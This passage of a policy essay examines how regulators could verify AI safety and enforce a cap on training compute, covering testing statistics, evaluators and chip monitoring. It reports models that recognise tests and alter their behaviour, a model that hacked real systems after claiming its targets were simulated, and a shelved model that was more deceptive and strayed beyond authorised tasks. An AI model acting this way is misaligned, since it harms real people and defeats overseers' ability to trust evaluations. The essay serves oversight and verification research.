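Three million tests at $10 each would cost $30 million, which may be affordable because it is small beside the cost of a frontier model. But with a failure rate of one in a million, a model that carried out a billion tasks a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Matching aviation's one-in-a-billion standard would take three billion tests, which would cost $30 billion at the same price per test.

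The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. If evaluators write 1,000 scenarios and generate 3,000 variations of each, a flaw that none of the scenarios touches will not show up in any of the three million tests. In the worst case, the verifier learns no more than it would from 1,000 independent tests, and the upper bound is 0.3 percent.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for situations that resemble the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests how much this matters. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which the model had broken into real systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. After discovering a fourth incident that this search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts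 of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or about one in 120 million.

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, presumably because most of the extra transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. A developer could truthfully quote the second rate to a regulator and still mislead them about how risky the model was when doing cybersecurity work.

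Deliberate attacks complicate testing further because attackers don't choose prompts at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might never come up in three million ordinary tests, but an attacker needs to find it only once.

### Models that recognise tests

A test also stops resembling real use if the model can detect that it is being tested. UK AISI has been tracking this and related problems, and published new results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 percent of runs of one alignment evaluation before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

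Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than only consider it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examines transcripts of automated audits with interpretability tools, which give some idea of what a network is representing internally. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

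Test recognition could greatly weaken these statistics. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, whatever it would do otherwise, those tests carry no information. At a suspicion rate of 43 percent, three million clean tests would count as only 1.7 million, and the bound would rise from one in a million to about one in 570,000. At 96 percent, they would count as 120,000, and the bound would be one in 40,000. This assumption is pessimistic, especially for the 96 percent figure, but a verifier who can't rule it out has to allow for it.

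It isn't clear whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognises that it is being tested. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size or direction of this effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, seems to have behaved worse because it thought it was in a test, whereas the usual fear is that a model will behave better in tests than in real use.

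UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Even if it had taken no such actions in any of the 43 runs, the 3/n rule would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 7 percent.

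Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

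They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. That is a good rule for a soft cap, because a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated is dangerous whatever it intends. Under this rule, failures count in full, while clean results may not.

Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more aware of being evaluated. A regulator would need to know which before raising a cap, because only better training would justify raising it.

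### Getting better evidence

One way to deal with test recognition is to use interpretability tools, which can detect suspicions that a model never puts into words. Anthropic tries to do this in its audits. But awareness matters less than what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave.

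An evaluator could check whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signal associated with that suspicion and repeating the tests. If the behaviour didn't change, the verifier could again count all three million tests as evidence. But the tools might have found only part of the signal, in which case an unchanged result would be misleading.

Another approach is to monitor real use, which avoids relying on tests to resemble it and provides far more data than any set of tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The system combines probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and further automated investigation with a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

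However, the bound is weaker if the monitor misses some failures. If it catches only half of them, n tasks with no alarm give an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes six million tasks. If it mainly misses failures that the model is trying to hide, we can learn almost nothing from the bound about those failures, which matter most.

Monitoring is also getting harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI were likely to change. In its tests of unreleased models, UK AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring work. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

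One of these properties is that people can read a model's chain of thought and see what it is planning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds significant consensus among developers and researchers that this is valuable and under threat. It recommends that companies publish several indicators, including how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A regulator could go further and make such an indicator part of the condition for lifting the cap. A developer whose latest model was harder to monitor than the last would then have to explain why it should be allowed to train a larger one.

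Even perfect monitoring would come late, because people have to use a model before anyone can monitor its use. Monitoring also produces evidence about the existing model, so it doesn't solve the problem of extrapolating to the next one.

Testing during training covers the new model itself and can start before the model is capable enough to recognise a test. If evaluators test each checkpoint for both bad behaviour and the ability to recognise tests, they can see whether the two change together. If the bad behaviour disappears just as the model learns to recognise tests, the model has probably not become safer.

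An early checkpoint that is too weak to recognise a test is usually also too weak to do much harm, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how the finished model will behave. Later checkpoints matter more, but they may recognise that they are being tested. To trust their results, a verifier would again need interpretability tools good enough to show that the model would behave the same way if it didn't recognise the test.

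## Who checks safety and who decides

A soft cap needs both an outside verifier and an authority that can refuse to raise it. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders began to see far more of the work inside AI companies, but they gained no power to hold a model back. The companies kept that power, and a government department had also used it in one case that summer, before the government had finished its framework for reviewing models.

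### What makes a checker independent

A checker's independence depends on who pays it, who appoints it, how much access it gets, and whether it can publish its findings or refuse approval. If a checker sees only what the company chooses to show, its conclusions depend on the company, even when someone else pays for the check.

| Checker | Who pays | Who appoints | Access | Power to publish or refuse |
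|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The company | The company | Nearly everything | Whatever executives allow |
| Paid auditor | The company | The company | What the contract covers | Publishes if the contract allows; cannot refuse |
| Embedded evaluator | No settled system | The company, so far | At best, close to an employee's | Publishes with some redactions; cannot refuse |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | Mostly what companies agree to give | Can refuse only if a law allows it |
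| International agency (none exists yet) | Member states | Member states | Whatever a treaty grants | Whatever a treaty grants |

A company's own safety team usually knows the most about a model but is the least free to act on that knowledge. Other industries add paid auditors, but an audit can mislead people even if nobody lies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm to test its safety controls within a narrow scope they have agreed. The firm issues a favourable report, and customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system. The problem is worse if the firm also helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work. Her firm sells AI assurance and might well gain from such rules, but auditors of company accounts already work under similar ones.

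Letting developers choose their auditor is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that each auditor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and that their errors are independent. A developer that quietly tries three auditors and submits the best report will get an unsafe model approved with probability

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

With ten auditors the figure is 65 percent. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors to developers. It could also pay auditors from a levy on all developers, so no auditor's income would depend on pleasing one client.

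Government institutes have no commercial stake in whether a model is judged safe. In the United States, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no company can replicate. But the government lacks guaranteed access to models, the newest evaluation methods and the developers' talent. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. That would be quick, but the government could also acquire the skills and access it needs to evaluate models on its own.

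An international agency would be the hardest for any one company to influence, since no company could dismiss it. Its member states might still protect their own developers.

### What each level of access shows

A checker with the lowest level of access can only query the finished model, as a customer would. Getting dangerous help this way shows that the model is unsafe, but failing to get it is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the safeguards may be hiding an ability or the model may have detected the test. A checker with deeper access can test a version without safeguards, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its weights and internal activity for signs that it has detected a test.

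Even complete access to the finished model doesn't show how the company trained it or used it before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. While only employees are using a misaligned model, it could also try to corrupt its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

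Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They all concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Each requires a different kind of access:

- **Training did not reward subversion.** The checker needs the training data and records of what the training reinforced.
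- **Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.** The checker needs the model, preferably at several checkpoints, and enough computing power to test it properly.
- **The model never attempted subversion while employees were using it.** The checker needs the logs of internal use.
- **Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.** The checker needs the monitoring systems themselves, and permission to try to fool them.

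Someone with a customer's access could test only part of the second claim.

Before evaluators began working inside companies' offices, the most thorough outside reviews were based on a company's private documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it did the same for a section on automated research. Each time, METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make, and it published both reviews. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged whether the report gave enough information for each major claim, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave certain evidence out of the report. Reviewers can find bad arguments this way, but they largely have to trust that the documents are accurate and complete.

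Private documents can change how a public statement reads. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report from August. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

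Nothing in the public sentence was false. But if a law slowed down any company whose research had doubled in speed, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would determine whether the law applied, and the public would have to take METR's word for it.

People who rely on an audit report need to know how deep the check went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four assurance levels to show this, from a time-limited audit of a system up to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A regulator could tie these levels to the cap, so that each increase in permitted compute required a deeper check than the last.

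### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" that OpenAI would follow.

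Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. It also admitted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

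A team from METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, so they cannot hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward fit for the independence requirement because it makes money by helping clients adopt AI and is investing alongside the company it evaluates, while METR fits better as a nonprofit.

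*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

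These are good terms for access and publication, but they don't address appointment or the power to refuse. Anthropic chose METR, and METR can't block Anthropic's decisions.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices. Each evaluator gets the access its assessment needs, not the general access an employee has. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

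Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess the company's four claims about subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee's warning could therefore reach the public only as a note that Apollo was unable to publish something, which is better than silence but gives a regulator little to act on.

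Mowshowitz concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised on 12 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires little, however, and he thinks it plausible that the arrangement satisfies OpenAI's later commitment under it.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of control:

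1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

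Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because a company could satisfy the accord's third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and never speaks to a researcher. As Desai points out in criticizing the accord, it doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Its final layer leaves the response to the company's own board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," though the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

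Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Anthropic has gone a long way towards giving evaluators access, but for their findings to carry weight, someone must have the authority to say no.

### Two decisions to hold a model back

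Checking a model's safety and deciding whether to lift the cap are different jobs. An evaluator might report a 2 percent chance that a planned model would escape its developer's control. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the stakes and on what people would lose by waiting, and whoever decides should be accountable to the public. Separating the two jobs also protects the evaluator. If an unfavourable report automatically blocked a model worth billions of dollars, the company would have a strong reason to pressure the report's author.

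Whoever decides might ignore the report or never receive one. Under OpenAI's proposed federal law, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI's evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI's staffing therefore limits how effective the mandatory evaluation can be.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

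OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It deserves credit for a costly decision, but others had to rely largely on its account to know whether the November model met the standard that the September model had failed.

The US government had acted very differently three months earlier, when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both returned on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

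The order gave officials until 1 August to finish that framework, so the criterion used in June cannot have come from it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed them, and that officials would not comment on whether they would publish the framework. According to The Information, officials were still refusing to release information about it in November. Outsiders therefore had no published framework for judging the withdrawal or the return 19 days later.

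OpenAI had a safety standard but answered to nobody else in applying it. The Commerce Department was independent of the company and had legal authority, but it was not applying a published safety standard. An outsider could not easily have shown that either decision was wrong. A soft cap differs from a discretionary one in that outsiders can easily show when a decision is wrong. The June case does show that a government can stop a leading model quickly.

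Some evidence has to stay secret because it would help attackers or competitors, but the condition for lifting the cap and the official's reasons can be public. For the secret evidence, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator, which could check whether the public version leaves out anything important. It also wants someone other than the company to settle disputes over redactions.

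### Objections to outside checkers

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The argument is that large companies can afford audits and will help write the standards, so the rules keep smaller rivals out. The Institute for Security and Technology sees some merit in this worry. Mandatory audits would act as a tollbooth for a startup about to reach the frontier, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the threshold or who pays. A regulator that keeps updating its standards is also constantly open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology.

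A cap on training compute is an odd way to protect the leading developers, though, because it restricts them first. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop the developer in the earlier example from training its next model, while a startup with a tenth of the compute could carry on. The condition for lifting the cap is more open to capture, because incumbents could shape it around tests that their own models pass. Requiring public consultation and written reasons for each change would make this harder, but it would also slow revisions in a field where tests go out of date quickly.

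Karpf fears that evaluators will be too soft on the companies. He argues that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that monitoring doesn't work without that threat. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there, and one who earned the same would probably be paid with money from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

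METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) writes that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. He adds that it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

METR's correction of the factor-of-two statement is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic in public. But that correction did Anthropic very little harm, and nobody knows what would happen if METR's findings threatened to delay a major model. The objection about authority is stronger, and METR's integrity can't answer it, though a law could. Amodei's November outline would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, and legislators could add public funding and a waiting period before an evaluator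 may join a company it has assessed.

There may not be enough skilled people to do this work. OpenAI's proposal assumes an industry of certified private assessors that does not yet exist. Money is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year, which would pay for 500 assessors at $800,000 each, twice Karpf's entry-level salary. But METR has a team of only six at Anthropic, as does Apollo at OpenAI, and most people with the right skills already work for the AI companies. Desai adds that technical evaluators and professional auditors know different things, and neither can assess everything alone. Since there are only about five frontier developers, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a single government team might be faster to build and more independent than a new private industry.

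If a government decides when to raise the cap, officials could use a vague standard to hold back a company they dislike and call it caution. The June withdrawal shows how much power officials already have, though it doesn't prove they have done this. Raising the cap for every company at once would prevent favouritism, but it would let a careless developer benefit from a careful one's evidence, as under *Rolling Thresholds*. Approving companies one at a time avoids that problem but gives officials more room for favouritism, so it would need a precise condition for approval and a right of appeal to a court.

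Finally, an official may have a stronger incentive to refuse than to approve. If an approved model causes a disaster, everyone will know whom to blame, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits of a safe model that never existed. Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 times as much as a safe model would bring in benefits, and let p be the probability of disaster. Approval is worthwhile for society if

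100p < 1 − p

which means that p is below about 1 percent. If the official bears all the blame for a disaster but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefits, the right-hand side shrinks to 0.1 × (1 − p), and the official will approve only if p is below about 0.1 percent. Every model between the two figures stays on the shelf although society would gain from it.

Other pressures, including company lobbying and fear of falling behind China, push officials towards approval. Some bias towards refusal is sensible when a disaster might be irreversible, since officials can correct a wrongful delay later. But if they never approve anything, a soft cap is a hard cap in practice. OpenAI proposed letting developers proceed when officials miss a deadline. A deadline would help if missing it instead forced officials to publish a decision with reasons, because they would have to name the missing evidence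 and the developer would know what to look for.

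## How anyone could tell that the cap is obeyed

Somebody outside the companies has to be able to spot a training run that breaks the cap. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips a developer has declared are doing what it says, and they have to find any chips it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way and describes six layers of checks that states could build: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. But nobody has yet built and tested the three technical layers well enough to stop a determined state, and the other three depend on people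 revealing what they know.

### Why large runs are visible

The chip in the earlier examples sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer that wants to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time therefore needs

10²⁷ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000 chips

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts and describes what sites of various sizes look like from outside.

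| Training run | Chips, for 100 days | Power | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | A huge data centre |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | A data centre with a large cooling plant |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | About three shipping containers |

Cooling equipment reveals large sites. A building with 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much bigger buildings. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

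A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost eight years, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. A run of 10²⁶ would take about nine and a half months, and one of 10²⁵ only 29 days. So if satellites can find every site with at least 10,000 chips, a cap of 10²⁷ has a comfortable margin, a cap of 10²⁶ has very little, and a cap of 10²⁵ has none.

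The margin shrinks if a state tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect the largest of these to be hard to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

A lower cap therefore requires inspectors to control more of the world's hardware. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is among the easiest to check. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and to make that enforceable it requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Better algorithms also make a cap harder to check. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years, and a run of that size needs only 3,600 chips for 100 days. Better chips add to the difficulty,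 because a 10-megawatt site then holds more computing power.

### Chip registers and location checks

A register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every chip as it left, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that in the worst case governments could halt production.

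Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent to particular sites. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with access to sales records should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A million of the chips in the earlier example could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, if somebody managed to gather them in one place.

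The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, just enough for a 10²⁷ run in 100 days. Their owners would have to bring them together, power them and keep the project secret, which lowers the risk. For a cap of 10²⁴, though, a thousandth of the missing chips, or about 300, would be enough.

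A register goes out of date when somebody moves a chip, and location checks are meant to detect such moves. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the server's message shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone can copy the key to another machine.

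This technology is now entering use, mainly to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, a check can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in. The tool covers 100,000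 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a mechanism for verifying where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its November announcement makes it hard to believe that tracking is outright infeasible.

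Registers and location checks reveal how many chips a company has and where it keeps them. Companies and armed forces both consider this information sensitive, but it reveals nothing about the company's models or whether the chips are training one.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can visit a declared site, compare serial numbers with the register, look at how cables connect the chips, and install tamper-proof cameras. They will learn the layout of the building and the scale of the operation, but they do not need to see any code or weights. Governments could start now, since inspections need trained people and legal access more than new technology.

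Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for by moving chips away beforehand. Nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice to prevent such preparation. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but is right that inspections are more useful when companies can't prepare for them. Officials could fix the problem when they write the detailed rules.

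Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is switched off, but they can't tell by looking at a running rack whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready.

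A soft cap needs tools for verifying training more than a pause does. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two goals. Under inference-only verification, the monitored chips may run approved models but may not train anything. Under training verification, they may train, and the verifier checks that the training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification more technically demanding and worries that much of the field's effort is going into the easier goal. Plan A, for example, would begin with inference only. But a soft cap normally permits training up to the limit, so its verifiers have to check training from the first day.

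### Recognising training from outside the chip

Training a model uses electricity in a different pattern from serving customers, so a verifier can learn something about a chip's work without seeing the data it processes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that total power use can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Finer measurements of power use are much better at telling workloads apart.

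Some researchers have used labelled examples to teach programs to tell AI training from other work. Two such programs were right 97 and 98 percent of the time, but were much less reliable against some disguises they had never seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach, in which a verifier first records what the permitted work looks like on the developer's chip and then raises an alarm at anything that looks different. The verifier doesn't need to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise training.

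Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the model had only 168 million parameters, about 1/3,000 as many as the 500-billion-parameter example, and nobody changed how the training was hidden to evade the detector.

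If the same false-alarm rate held for each of 290,000 chips, the verifier would get about 33,000 false alarms an hour. That may be manageable, because a large forbidden run would set off thousands of chips at once and a verifier could ignore isolated alarms. A worse problem is that if the developer manages to include training in the original recording, the detector may treat it as normal from then on and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggests testing the detector with work that the verifier knows to be training, though this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

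The sensors are attractive because they reveal very little about a company's models. To check a soft cap, however, the verifier also has to know how much training has taken place. One of the chips in the example performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning at set fractions of the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers already have most of the information this requires, but they would have to pool their counts. Otherwise, a customer could split its training among several providers and stay below the limit with each.

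### Re-running samples of declared training

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. During the run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the code and data used since the last one. It gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone later altered the record. The verifier then picks some stretches of the run at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

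The verifier needs to check only a small sample because it chooses the stretches at random. If 60 stretches all match, then by the 3/n rule less than about 5 percent of all the stretches are false. In a run of 10,000 equal stretches, repeating 60 takes 0.6 percent of the original compute. An undeclared 5 percent would rarely matter for a cap.

This shows that the declared run took place as described, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the compute used in the declared work with what the data centre could have done, as estimated from power meters and other sensors. The method can be no more accurate than that estimate. If the estimate is uncertain by 10 percent at a site with 290,000 chips, the work of 29,000 chips could go unnoticed, which is enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

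*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another way to look for undeclared work. The verifier records hashes and times for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. Later, the developer has to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The verifier can't read the data from the hashes, and it needs to watch only the site's link to the outside world instead of every chip.

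Re-running exposes more valuable secrets than any other method of checking, because somebody's computer has to handle the weights, the code and the data. The usual solution is a small cluster that both sides have inspected, with a very slow connection to the outside. If at most 1,000 bits a second can leak out, a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take about 250 years to steal. But a page describing a new training method is only about 20,000 bits and would leak in 20 seconds. Rival states may therefore trust this arrangement with their weights but not with their ideas. In principle they could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but these need far too much computing power to cover a whole training run.

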